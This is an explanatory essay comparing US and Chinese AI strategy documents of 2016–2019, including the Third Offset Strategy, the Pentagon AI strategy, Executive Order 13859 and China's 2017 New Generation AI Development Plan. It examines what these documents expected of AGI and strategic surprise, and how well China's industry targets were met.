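# US and Chinese AI strategy documents of the late 2010s, and what they expected of artificial general intelligence

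## Which documents are at issue, and what is strategic surprise?

Between 2016 and 2019, the governments of the United States and China published a series of reports, plans and military strategies that made artificial intelligence (AI) a national priority. The main American texts are a White House report of October 2016, an executive order of February 2019 and a Pentagon strategy whose public summary came out the day after that order. The central Chinese text is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. Officials in both countries wrote mostly about systems built for particular jobs, and much less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with the full breadth of human ability. A government could want to lead in AI without fearing that the other would build AGI first and gain a sudden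 and decisive advantage from it.

### Narrow AI and general AI

The clearest official definitions of the period come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House report just mentioned. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, used "narrow AI" for systems that address specific application areas, such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. It added that engineers building narrow AI draw on a common toolkit, but each problem also seems to need its own algorithms, so nobody had managed to extend a single narrow solution into a general one.

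The council used "general AI", or AGI, to mean a notional future system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". A chess program that beats every living player is still narrow, because it exceeds human ability at only one task. It also counts as a "below-human-level application", because "human level" here refers to human ability as a whole. Chinese writers call the same idea 通用人工智能 (general AI), and sometimes 强人工智能 (strong AI).

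JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, defined AGI a little differently in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It described AGI as a small research area that seeks machines able to perform any task a human might, and tied it to long-term goals and intent. A system that matched people on every mental task but had no aims of its own would be AGI by the council's definition but perhaps not by JASON's. The council's definition is more useful for questions about power between states, since a rival would benefit from the system's abilities either way. JASON's definition helps clarify the word "autonomous", which appears often in military documents of these years. The panel insisted that a drone that follows complex rules without a pilot is not a step towards a machine that sets its own goals.

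### Why governments took notice

Around 2010 deep learning, an old technique, began to work far better than specialists had expected. It uses networks of many layers of simple units, each of which combines its inputs into an output and passes it on. Engineers train the network by adjusting its parameters, often millions of them, until its answers fit a large set of examples. JASON attributed the improvement to graphics processors fast enough to train much larger networks and to big collections of labelled data. The National Science and Technology Council illustrated the pace of progress with a popular image-recognition contest, in which the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015. The human error rate on the same measure is about 5 percent.

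Go made the change clear to people who did not follow error rates. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to none in his home country, China, in the town of Wuzhen. The JASON scientists noted that people had long thought Go required something like general human intelligence. One could read the result as a sign that general intelligence was near, or as proof that Go had never required it. The National Science and Technology Council leaned firmly toward the second view of such feats, and called it tempting but wrong to infer broad ability from success at one task.

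The White House report followed the Seoul match by seven months, and the State Council completed its plan six weeks after the Wuzhen match. Six weeks is hardly enough time to draft a national plan that runs to 2030, so Ke Jie's defeat can at most have added urgency to work already under way.

### The documents and their authority

Alongside the texts named so far stand a federal research plan, two Chinese plans from ministry level, a Chinese defence white paper and the two broad security strategies of the first Trump administration, in which AI is one subject among many. In order of date:

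| Date | Document | Issuing body | Main audience | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | "Internet Plus" AI three-year implementation plan | China: four central bodies, led by the National Development and Reform Commission | Ministries, local governments, firms | Administrative guidance |
| October 2016 | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | US: National Science and Technology Council | Federal agencies, the public | None; recommendations |
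| October 2016 | *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* | US: National Science and Technology Council | Federal research funders | Guidance; no money attached |
| January 2017 | Study of AI and AGI | US: JASON, for the Pentagon's research office | Defence officials with a technical background | None; outside advice |
| July 2017 | New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan | China: State Council | Ministries and provincial governments | Directive to officials; not a statute |
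| December 2017 | Three-year action plan for the AI industry, 2018–2020 | China: Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Local industry departments, firms | Ministry-level guidance |
| December 2017 | National Security Strategy | US: the President | Congress, agencies, foreign governments | Statute requires the report; its contents are policy |
| January 2018 | National Defense Strategy (public summary) | US: Secretary of Defense | Armed forces, Congress, allies | Internal direction; full text classified |
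| June 2018; summary February 2019 | Department of Defense AI strategy | US: Department of Defense | Full text: the department. Summary: universities, technology firms, the public | Internal direction; full text classified |
| 11 February 2019 | Executive Order 13859 | US: the President | Federal agencies | Binding on agencies, within the law and available funds |
| July 2019 | Defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era* | China: State Council Information Office | Foreign and domestic public | None; statement of policy |

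None of these texts is legislation, though Congress did legislate on military AI in the same years. Section 238(e) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 legally required the Pentagon's senior official for AI to complete a study of the subject. The department's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center then asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for an independent assessment. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020) presents that assessment.

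An executive order is the closest to that on the American list. A president uses one to direct the executive branch, and a later president can revoke it. In *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published in the Federal Register, Donald Trump told agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority in their budget proposals, and set deadlines of 90 to 180 days for various reports and plans. Under the closing provisions, agencies act only as far as Congress has appropriated money, and nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. The order oddly defines "artificial intelligence", for its own purposes, as the full extent of federal investments in AI, a budget category that doesn't specify what kind of machine the President had in mind.

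The State Council's plan has no exact American counterpart. The council issued it as a notice to provincial governments and central ministries, instructing them to carry it out. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, did not pass it, and it lacks the standing of a formal administrative regulation. Its force comes from the chain of command, since officials answer to their superiors and the opening lines invoke the requirements of both the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls the plan both "aspirational" and a "top-level design blueprint", and both descriptions fit. It sets broad goals to 2030 and leaves much of the detail to lower bodies, such as the industry ministry, which wrote its own three-year plan that December. In practice the plan carries more weight than a White House report, though its targets are not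 legal duties.

The White House report is not binding. An interagency subcommittee wrote it after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses, and the council's technology committee agreed with its contents. The report is good evidence of what the Obama administration's science officials believed in October 2016, but much weaker evidence of what the government did later, because that administration left office three months after the report came out.

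The Pentagon strategy requires more caution because only a summary of it is public. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defence, approved a classified version in June 2018, and the department released an unclassified summary on 12 February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). Under the strategy, any of the department's AI projects costing more than $15 million must go to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center for vetting. The Center for Public Integrity, in *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence*, described the summary's aim as persuading academics and Silicon Valley firms to help arm the military. The department therefore had reason to be selective about what it published, and the classified text may still cover subjects that the summary omits.

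JASON's study has no authority of its own. It records advice that officials received, but not how they responded to it. The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sponsored the study. The panel's briefings were unclassified and came largely from universities, and none covered the Pentagon's own development programmes.

### Strategic surprise

A strategic surprise is a rival's sudden gain in capability that a government did not foresee and that changes the balance of power. Many surprises do not change that balance. In *Ascertaining a Strategic Surprise*, Inboden (2019) gives the example of Adama Barrow's defeat of Yahya Jammeh, the long-time ruler of the Gambia, which was a surprise but not a strategic one. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) use a related test for technology, under which a development must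 unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions, alter a strategic domain and so require a major response. They concede that whether a surprise counts as strategic then depends partly on how policymakers choose to react.

The standard example of strategic surprise is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. It fits the definition imperfectly because, according to the CIA, the launch stunned the American public and press but not the policy and intelligence communities. The agency's analysts had briefed President Eisenhower on the Soviet programme from 1955 and reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, cites an intelligence estimate of March 1957 that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite before the end of that year. Sputnik was a modest technical feat, and Van Atta, in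 *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, attributes its importance to its psychological effect. The military implication was still serious, because the CIA's analysts took the ability to launch a satellite as a sign that missiles able to reach the United States would follow.

So the government had been warned, but the country was still unprepared, which is the usual pattern. For *Capability Surprise* (2009), the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, reviewed half a century of surprises and found that someone had foreseen nearly every one. Decision makers had lost the warning among hundreds of others, or had found the risk easier to ignore than to act on. Langan Riekhof and Lin see the same split in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers.

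Sputnik also led the United States to create the Advanced Research Projects Agency, later DARPA, on 7 February 1958 as the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. According to DARPA's *Strategic Vision*, its original mission was to prevent technological surprise, and it later added the aim of creating such surprise for adversaries. In October 2016, the month of the White House report, DARPA's website said that the United States would be "the initiator and not the victim" of strategic technological surprises. Its director used much the same language before a House subcommittee in March 2018, in Walker (2018), *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker*. American defence officials had therefore routinely worried about surprise for sixty years, and the word may be only inherited vocabulary when it appears in a document about AI. For example, the JASON study's table of contents lists a section on "Signatures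 and Technological Surprise", but the section itself is titled "Optimizations" and is about making neural networks run more efficiently.

AI could produce a strategic surprise in two quite different ways. One is a narrow-AI surprise, in which a rival gains an edge by being first to field a system for one task, such as picking out targets or breaking into networks. The Defense Science Board called the general pattern rapid fielding. The United States may know all about the technology and still misjudge how soon a rival will field it, often because it assumes that the rival's procurement is as slow as its own. The damage can be severe, but it starts from one task, and the loser usually has some idea of what to copy or counter.

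In an AGI surprise, a rival suddenly obtains a general system. This would be closer to the board's other source of surprise, a laboratory breakthrough. The rival would gain an advantage in every kind of mental work at once, including weapons design, intelligence analysis and AI research, and faster AI research might widen its lead further. This has never happened. The boundary between narrow and AGI surprises is also not always clear. A narrow system that broke every cipher might be decisive alone, and a general system that arrived in small, visible steps would not surprise anyone who was watching.

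The distinction between a narrow-AI surprise and an AGI surprise matters most when officials write of a race. An official who urges faster adoption because a rival is putting AI into its weapons fears a narrow-AI surprise, however dramatic the language. To show that a government expected an AGI surprise, we need evidence that its officials had a general system in mind and saw a real possibility that a rival would suddenly have one.

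## How did the United States make AI a strategic priority?

The American case for AI as a source of national power began with a worry in the Pentagon about missiles. By 2015, defence officials thought Russia and China were close to matching the precision-guided weapons behind a quarter-century of American military superiority. They responded with the Third Offset Strategy, a search for new technology, and new ways of using it, that would restore the American lead. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, gave the fullest account of the strategy in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), a December speech to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

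### The Third Offset Strategy

Work described an offset strategy as a way to deter a larger opponent without matching its numbers. In the 1950s the United States offset the Soviet Union's numerical advantage with small nuclear weapons for the battlefield. The threat to use them lost credibility once the Soviet nuclear arsenal equalled the American one, because any use risked an all-out nuclear exchange. In the 1970s Pentagon planners turned to conventional weapons accurate enough to serve the same purpose. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a talk he gave in Brussels in April 2016, Work dated the success of this second offset to 1984. By then, he argued, the Soviet general staff had accepted that it could not reach its goals in Europe by conventional means.

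According to Work, the American lead was shrinking for two reasons. At least two large states were spending heavily to match the United States in guided weapons, and fourteen years of war in the Middle East had distracted the Pentagon. American deterrence depends on moving forces across oceans. An opponent whose long-range missiles were as numerous and accurate as America's could keep those forces out of a region, or strike them hard once they arrived, while also attacking their networks. *Is the U.S. Military's Plan to Keep its Edge Fatally Flawed?*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, noted that this focus on war with major powers broke sharply with the previous fifteen years.

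AI entered as the proposed remedy. According to NDU Press (2016), the National Defense University's publisher, Work drew on two studies from 2015, a Defense Science Board study of autonomy and a long-range review of research. He named five components:

- learning machines, which find patterns in data and can react faster than people
- human-machine collaboration, in which a computer helps a person decide
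- assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics for soldiers
- human-machine combat teaming, in which people fight alongside unmanned vehicles
- semi-autonomous weapons that keep working under cyber and electronic attack.

Work illustrated how the parts would fit together with a salvo of seven missiles fired at a group of ships. One missile flies high, tracks how the ships defend themselves and detects something not in its library. It sends this over a network to a learning machine, which proposes a change of tactics. A human commander adjusts the plan, and the next seven missiles fly with altered software. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reported that Work later reduced the strategy to a hypothesis that AI and autonomy would bring "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming".

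Work drew some of his evidence that people and machines work best together from chess. In 2005, two amateurs with three personal computers had beaten a field of grandmasters and chess machines. The example is now out of date, because the strongest chess programs no longer gain anything from a human partner. Work also guessed that authoritarian governments, which distrust their own people, would drift towards full automation, while American forces would gain from the initiative of their troops. He supported this with Soviet plans for an automated strike system and a remark by Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, about fully robotic units. This is weak evidence for a claim about how whole political systems use technology, though Work did call it a hypothesis.

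In Brussels he said explicitly that he meant narrow AI, and gave cruise control and parking sensors as examples. He said the military wanted more help of this kind, not Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. People would always decide whether to use lethal force, he said, although a machine might have to handle the defence against sixty incoming missiles.

In 2015 Work warned his audience not to count on a lasting advantage from AI, because companies were driving the technology and every competitor would have access to it. He wanted the United States to be a "fast leader" with other countries chasing it. He compared the situation to the years between the world wars, when all the major armies had access to tanks, radios and aircraft, and Germany gained its edge by combining them. In the terms used above, this is a fear of narrow-AI surprise. Brookings' *Technology and the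 Third Offset Foster Innovation* likewise contrasted the third offset with the earlier two, whose planners had known the end state they were working towards.

In 2015, Work told his audience to expect $12 billion to $15 billion in the next budget for war games, experiments and demonstrations. That sum was for testing all five components, so it does not measure spending on AI research.

### Public benefit at the White House

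The White House report of October 2016 came from a different part of the same administration, and its tone is much calmer. The President's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, signed its covering letter. Officials from the White House science office and the Commerce Department chaired the group that wrote it. The group also included the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency, but the report opens its policy chapters with "Applications of AI for Public Good", and its leading examples are health care, transport, the environment and criminal justice.

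The National Science and Technology Council put federal spending on unclassified research in AI-related technologies at about $1.1 billion in 2015, with a preliminary estimate of $1.2 billion for 2016. It wanted more for economic reasons, not because of rivals. Companies do too little basic research because they bear the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. The council cited economic studies suggesting that the country spent only a quarter to a half of what would be best for growth. Jason Furman, who chaired the President's Council of Economic Advisers, had said that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

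The council wrote of AI's "strategic importance" and advised the government to monitor progress abroad for early warning of important changes. But its passage on other countries is about cooperation. It lists six governments with which American officials had discussed AI: Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy. The list omits China and Russia, and the passage names no rival. The council suggested that the most important defence uses of AI might be in areas such as logistics, maintenance and medical care.

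In 2016, the Obama administration was making two different arguments for AI. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work had been naming Russia and China as military competitors for almost a year when the White House science office published a report about shared benefits. The talk of rivalry therefore began before the Trump administration, under which the Pentagon's argument became part of the President's own strategy.

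### China and Russia enter the national strategy

The change came with the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017), which Trump issued that December. It accuses China and Russia of "attempting to erode American security and prosperity" and calls them revisionist powers, states that want to overturn the existing order. It also rejects the assumption behind two decades of policy, that trade and membership of international institutions would turn rivals into trustworthy partners.

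AI has a small place in this argument. It comes last in the prosperity chapter's list of eight technologies critical to growth and security, after data science, encryption, autonomous technologies, gene editing, new materials, nanotechnology and advanced computing. The White House singled it out only to add that the field was progressing especially fast. Later in the document, the White House warned that rivals would combine stolen and purchased personal data with AI to improve their intelligence work. It also claimed that China already used AI to rate its citizens' loyalty and decide who got jobs, which overstated what China's patchy social-credit trials could do.

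Trump's advisers wanted to "regain the element of surprise" by fielding inventions at the pace of modern industry. They blamed slow procurement, as the Defense Science Board had in 2009, and did not ask for a scientific breakthrough. The strategy also accuses China and other competitors of stealing intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. To stop technology leaking out, it proposes screening foreign investment more tightly and considering visa limits for science students from certain countries.

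There was a lot of Chinese investment to screen. The Jamestown Foundation's *Technological Entanglement*, published soon after the strategy, reports that investors based in China backed 641 deals with American technology companies between 2012 and mid-2017. The deals were worth $19 billion in total and focused on AI, robotics and virtual reality. American money was also flowing into Chinese AI companies, and Google had just opened a laboratory in China. The two governments were starting to describe AI as a contest while their companies were still developing it partly together.

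The strategy made AI an official priority, but C4ISRNET's *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI* (2018) described the administration's plans for advancing AI as unclear.

On 19 January 2018, Secretary of Defense James Mattis released the Department of Defense's public *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018). The Congressional Research Service describes the strategy as the first National Defense Strategy that Congress had required. In the summary, competition between states replaces terrorism as the main concern of American security. AI is again one item in a list of technologies, including hypersonic weapons, directed energy and biotechnology, that would let the United States "fight and win the wars of the future".

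The department promised to "invest broadly" in military uses of autonomy and AI, and to apply commercial breakthroughs quickly. It listed this among eight areas for modernisation, with nuclear forces first. Much of the reasoning is Work's, including the point that commercial technology is available to everyone and so reduces the American lead. Work had stayed on as deputy secretary until July 2017, which helps explain why the department kept his argument under a new president.

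### The Pentagon's argument for speed

Five months later the Pentagon had a strategy for AI alone. Its public summary started from the premise that AI would transform every industry and change the character of the battlefield. It warned that other countries, "particularly China and Russia", were investing heavily in military AI, sometimes for uses that raised questions about human rights. According to the summary, those investments threatened to erode America's technological and operational advantages and destabilise the international order. It concluded that the United States and its allies had to adopt AI to keep their position and win future wars, and had to do so quickly because rivals were already moving.

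The department then warned that failure would leave the armed forces with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". Alliances would weaken, American companies would lose access to markets, living standards would decline and free societies would face growing challenges. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* interpreted this as portraying Chinese weapons development as an existential threat to the international order, and the Center for Public Integrity called the predicted consequences "apocalyptic".

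Most of the warning came from the National Defense Strategy of 2018, however, which contains nearly the same sentence about allies, markets and living standards, and the same phrase about legacy systems. The earlier document presents these as consequences of failing to meet the country's defence objectives as a whole and neglecting its armed forces. The AI strategy attached them to a failure to adopt AI, and added the line about free societies. The passage is therefore poor evidence that anyone in the Pentagon had worked out what losing an AI race would do. It is better evidence of how officials made the case for a new programme, by tying it to a strategy the secretary had already approved.

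The argument also relies on rivals' spending, which doesn't show that they are gaining. The public summary gives no estimate of how far China or Russia had got, though the classified version may well do so. Senator James Inhofe, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, told reporters on the day of the release that he thought both countries were ahead. He also said that AI was not his top priority, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

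The department feared being slow to use technology that already existed. It planned to "accelerate the adoption of AI" by running small trials, learning from them quickly and widely copying whatever worked. Several outsiders doubted that it could. In the National Security Institute's *NSI Experts Weigh In* (2019), the security entrepreneur Bryson Bort said that the department had long struggled with this way of developing software because of contracting and culture as well as technology. Charlotte Stanton of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Axios that fast experiments are hard to reconcile with the slow work of agreeing on ethical rules, which the strategy also promised.

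### The executive order

President Trump's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) describes the United States as the world leader in AI research and deployment, and calls keeping that lead of "paramount importance" to the country's economic and national security. It also directs agencies to open more federal data and computing power to researchers, help write technical standards and train workers.

The order doesn't mention China, as Axios noticed, though the Pentagon's strategy, released a day later, does. It instead directs the government to protect critical AI technology from "strategic competitors" and "adversarial nations". Most readers would have known which countries it meant. Bort thought the order, like the Pentagon's strategy, was based on the threats from China and Russia. Adam Pearlman, a former Pentagon lawyer writing in the same collection, thought the timing of the two documents showed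 that the White House was coordinating policy across the government.

The 2016 report by Obama's science advisers had described the United States as "a leader" in AI research that could help coordinate work around the world. Trump's order described the country as the leader and treated that lead as something to defend. Economic growth and better lives were still among the aims, but the order's opening sentence now listed national security alongside them.

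Responsibility for the policy had also spread beyond the White House science office, which had written the government's main statement on AI in 2016. Under Trump the post of science adviser was empty for almost two years, and in that time the National Security Council's staff and the Pentagon produced the texts that defined AI as a field of competition. The science office kept a role, because the order gave a committee of the National Science and Technology Council the job of coordinating civilian work. But by 2019 the office shared the subject with a defence department that had its own AI strategy and AI centre.

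### New institutions and the question of money

The Pentagon had created that centre, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in June 2018. Its first job was to get working AI into use across the armed forces. It ran "National Mission Initiatives", projects on urgent problems common to several services, and helped individual services with smaller projects. It was also meant to build shared resources, such as data, reusable tools, standards and cloud computing, and to recruit and train staff. The department also gave it a role in ethics and safety policy. DARPA and the military laboratories kept responsibility for longer-term research, so the centre focused on "near-term execution". Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, came from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. He is not related to Patrick Shanahan, who had approved the strategy.

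Congress also wanted advice from outside the Pentagon. In section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which became law on 13 August 2018, it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body of fifteen members. Leaders of congressional committees chose twelve of them, the secretary of defence two and the secretary of commerce one. The commission had to study what the United States needed to do to develop AI for its security and defence, including how the country compared with its competitors, how to find skilled people, and what ethics and the law of war required. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it until its final report in 2021, with Robert Work as vice-chairman.

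The funding was modest compared with the language. The Center for Public Integrity reported that neither the executive order nor the Pentagon's summary proposed any new money. It put the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's 2019 budget at $90 million, just over 0.01% of the defence budget, and cited a projection of $1.7 billion for total Pentagon AI spending over five years. That projection must omit a good deal, since DARPA alone had announced plans in September 2018 to invest more than $2 billion in AI over several years.

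The administration had already addressed the complaint about funding in the order, which left the amounts to Congress. That answer is fair but incomplete, because presidents propose budgets. The budget Trump sent to Congress a month after the order would have cut funding for the National Science Foundation, a main funder of academic computer science, by about 12 percent. Congress did not agree to the cut.

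In September 2019, the White House published its first agency-by-agency count of civilian AI research spending, which put the request for fiscal 2020 at $973.5 million. The following February, it proposed doubling that spending within two years. It is unclear from the 2020 request and the $1.1 billion figure for 2015 whether federal spending on AI research rose or fell while the government was declaring AI a priority, because the 2015 figure covered all unclassified research, including the military's, and the 2020 figure left out defence.

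## How did China make AI a strategic priority?

One of China's earliest national plans for AI was mostly about products. In May 2016 the National Development and Reform Commission (the country's economic planning ministry) and three other central bodies made AI part of "Internet Plus", a campaign to bring the internet into traditional industries. The *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists nine groups of projects. Two cover core technology and shared resources, such as public training data and computing clusters. The other seven cover products: smart homes, cars, drones and other unmanned craft, security systems, phones, wearable devices and robots.

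The planners wanted Chinese AI technology to match the international level by 2018 and the market to be worth hundreds of billions of yuan. They also wanted Chinese companies to export AI products and help shape international technical standards. Their aims abroad were commercial, and they left the armed forces out of the plan.

AI then rose quickly through the planning system. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), an Oxford study that draws on Ding's own translations of Chinese policy texts, traces the steps. In July 2016 the government announced a list of national "megaprojects", which receive substantial funding. AI was not on the original list, but the government added it in February 2017. Also in 2017, Premier Li Keqiang used the term "artificial intelligence" in the government's annual work report for the first time. The State Council released its own AI plan in July 2017.

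### The State Council's reasons

The 2017 Chinese plan opens by explaining why AI matters, and the first reason it gives is international competition. Without naming a rival, the State Council wrote here that the major developed countries were already using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security, and were competing over talent, standards and core technology. It said China's own situation had become "more complex", so the country had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative", in DigiChina's translation.

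The plan also aimed to build a "first-mover advantage", which assumes that whoever gets ahead early will be hard to catch, but it gave no reason to believe this. The goal is in tension with open-source sharing, one of the plan's basic principles, since a country that publishes its methods gives away part of its lead.

The economic argument was more pressing at home. China had entered what officials called the "new normal", a period of slower growth after decades of rapid expansion, and the State Council wanted AI to give the economy "new kinetic energy". Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, ranks this motive first and treats geopolitical influence as an added benefit. The Communist Party's legitimacy has rested heavily on growth since the market reforms of the late 1970s, and China can't become a leading AI power without a strong AI industry. The plan's headline numbers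 are all about industrial output, which fits this reading.

China also made AI a priority for the sake of "social governance", the party's term for managing society and keeping order. Some of this is ordinary public service, such as better medical care for an ageing population. But the plan also said AI would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", and so play an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability. Neither the White House report of 2016 nor Trump's executive order included a comparable argument.

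The State Council also warned in its plan that AI could change the structure of employment, violate privacy, unsettle legal and social theories and challenge international norms, and it called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. It told officials to focus on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. But it set a slow timetable for rules, with ethical norms in some areas by 2020 and a first set of laws by 2025, when it expected AI to be widely used in factories, hospitals, cities and national defence.

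China already ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents, according to the plan, and led in recognising speech and images. The drafters nevertheless admitted to a gap with the developed countries and listed what was missing:

- major original results in basic theory and core algorithms
- high-end chips, key equipment, materials and components
- important products, software and interfaces
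- research institutions and companies with international influence
- enough top researchers.

Ding's own comparison supports the list. He built an index of each country's share of the world's AI capability, using chips, data, research and commercial activity, and gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. China trailed on everything except data. The two countries would score equally only if data counted for more than four times as much as each of the other factors. Ding calls the index a first attempt, and it depends on what could be counted reliably in both countries.

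Chinese confidence grew within a year. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a Center for a New American Security report written after four trips to China in late 2018, says that China's leaders already believed the country was in the world's first rank in AI. A Tsinghua University study described a race between "two giants", China and the United States, but still found China weak in hardware, algorithms and top talent.

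### Targets and results

The plan has three stages. Ding describes them as catching up with the leaders, becoming one of them and then taking first place.

| Year | Main aim | Target for core AI industry | Target for related industries | Official figures so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan | More than 1 trillion yuan | Core industry: 51 billion yuan in 2019. "AI industry": 303.1 billion in 2020 |
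| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies world-leading | More than 400 billion yuan | More than 5 trillion yuan | Core industry: more than 1.2 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Lead the world; become its primary centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan | More than 10 trillion yuan | Not yet due |

Official figures conflict on whether China met its 2020 target. *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, gives a vice-minister of industry's figure of 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) for 2019. The core industry would have had to triple in a year to reach the target. But Xinhua (2021) put the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, twice the target, after growth of 15.1 percent. That growth rate implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019, five times the vice-minister's figure. The 303.1 billion figure came from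 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the vice-minister's own ministry. CAICT must have counted far more companies or products as AI.

The lower number seems closer to what the State Council meant. Ding cites a market researcher's estimate that the whole industry produced only 10 billion yuan in 2016, from which 150 billion would have been an ambitious but plausible target. Zeng cites a private estimate of 57 billion yuan for the core industry in 2019, and reports that most forecasts for 2020 fell well short of 150 billion. China therefore probably missed its first target by the narrow count, though it easily beat it by the broad one.

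It is clearer that China met its 2025 target of 400 billion yuan for the core AI industry. The industry minister announced in June 2022 that the industry had already passed that amount, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). A later minister, Li Lecheng, put it above 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025 in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and more than the 2030 target. The most recent official estimate, from CAICT in August 2026, is also above 1.2 trillion yuan, up 40 percent from 2024.

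But these numbers don't form one consistent series. The industry would have had to grow almost eightfold in two and a half years to get from 51 billion yuan in 2019 to the minister's figure of June 2022. The later numbers fit CAICT's broad count much better, so "core industry" seems to have taken on a broader meaning after 2019.

The measure may also count some output twice. Ding argues that the plan's targets refer to gross output, which includes what companies sell to each other, so a chip can count once when its maker sells it and again as part of the price of a server. The boundary between "core" and "related" industries is also unclear. Ding's best guess, based on the 2016 plan, is that the core means general-purpose technology such as chips, sensors and computer vision, while smart cars and robots are related industries. CAICT draws the line differently and attributes 55 percent of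 the AI industry chain to applications, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026).

Companies also had an incentive to call themselves AI companies, because the label attracted investors and subsidies. Zeng cites a Deloitte report that 90 or even 99 percent of China's AI companies were fake, though it is hard to treat those figures as measurements.

China has the large AI industry that the State Council wanted, even if applications are excluded. If CAICT's 55 percent share for applications applies to the 1.2 trillion yuan, the remainder is about 540 billion, which is still above the 2025 target. Output doesn't show whether China has fixed the weaknesses the plan listed, because a company can sell a lot of face-recognition software that runs on imported chips. It also doesn't show how much of the growth came from the plan, since AI industries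 grew quickly in other countries too.

### Ministries, provinces and companies

The State Council put an existing leading group on science and technology reform in charge of overall coordination. The Ministry of Science and Technology was to manage daily work through an AI Plan Implementation Office, with help from an advisory committee of experts. Research would follow a "1 + N" formula. The "1" was the new AI megaproject, which would fund basic theory and widely shared technology. The "N" was the other national research programmes, in fields from chips to brain science, that were to support AI work.

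This arrangement favoured the science ministry over its rivals. The 2016 plan had divided responsibility among four agencies, but Ding found no mention of the other three in the State Council's plan. He cites an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who saw the ministry staking its claim to high technology. But when the Implementation Office opened, 15 agencies had a part in the work, including the National Development and Reform Commission, and the industry ministry soon added its own three-year plan.

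The plan sets no overall budget. It tells officials to draw on existing funds and let the market provide most of the money. CNAS judged that national and local governments together were spending tens of billions of dollars on AI, and reported that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, about $14.7 billion. Ding reports that the state had invested more than $1 billion in Chinese start-ups, through funds set up by local governments and state companies. That sum covers only investment in start-ups, so it can't show how much of the committed money was spent.

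According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, the Chinese government assembled a "national team" of technology giants, each of which was to build an open platform in its own field for other developers to use. Unlike the "national champions" of older Chinese industrial policy, these companies were not protected from competitors. Smaller companies could seek state support in 16 application areas, using forms attached to the 2018 work plan in CSET's *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation*. The government also set up pilot zones to try out AI in fields such as medicine, transport and education, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Integration with Real Economy Fast Tracked* (2022).

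### Central command or umbrella?

Many Western analysts saw all this as centrally commanded. Zeng collects examples, including a 2018 article that described a "top-down approach" in which the state mobilises huge amounts of capital and labour for a specific target. A 2019 report for the US Congress said most analysts thought China's unified effort gave it a distinct advantage. Another writer contrasted a coordinated Chinese attempt to create a new world order with an American AI industry driven by markets and consumers.

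Ding and Zeng both reject this account. Ding argues that the plan formalised work that companies and local governments had already begun, each pursuing its own interests. Tianjin, for example, announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council released its plan. Zeng goes further and calls the strategy a slogan, deliberately vague so that everyone could find something in it.

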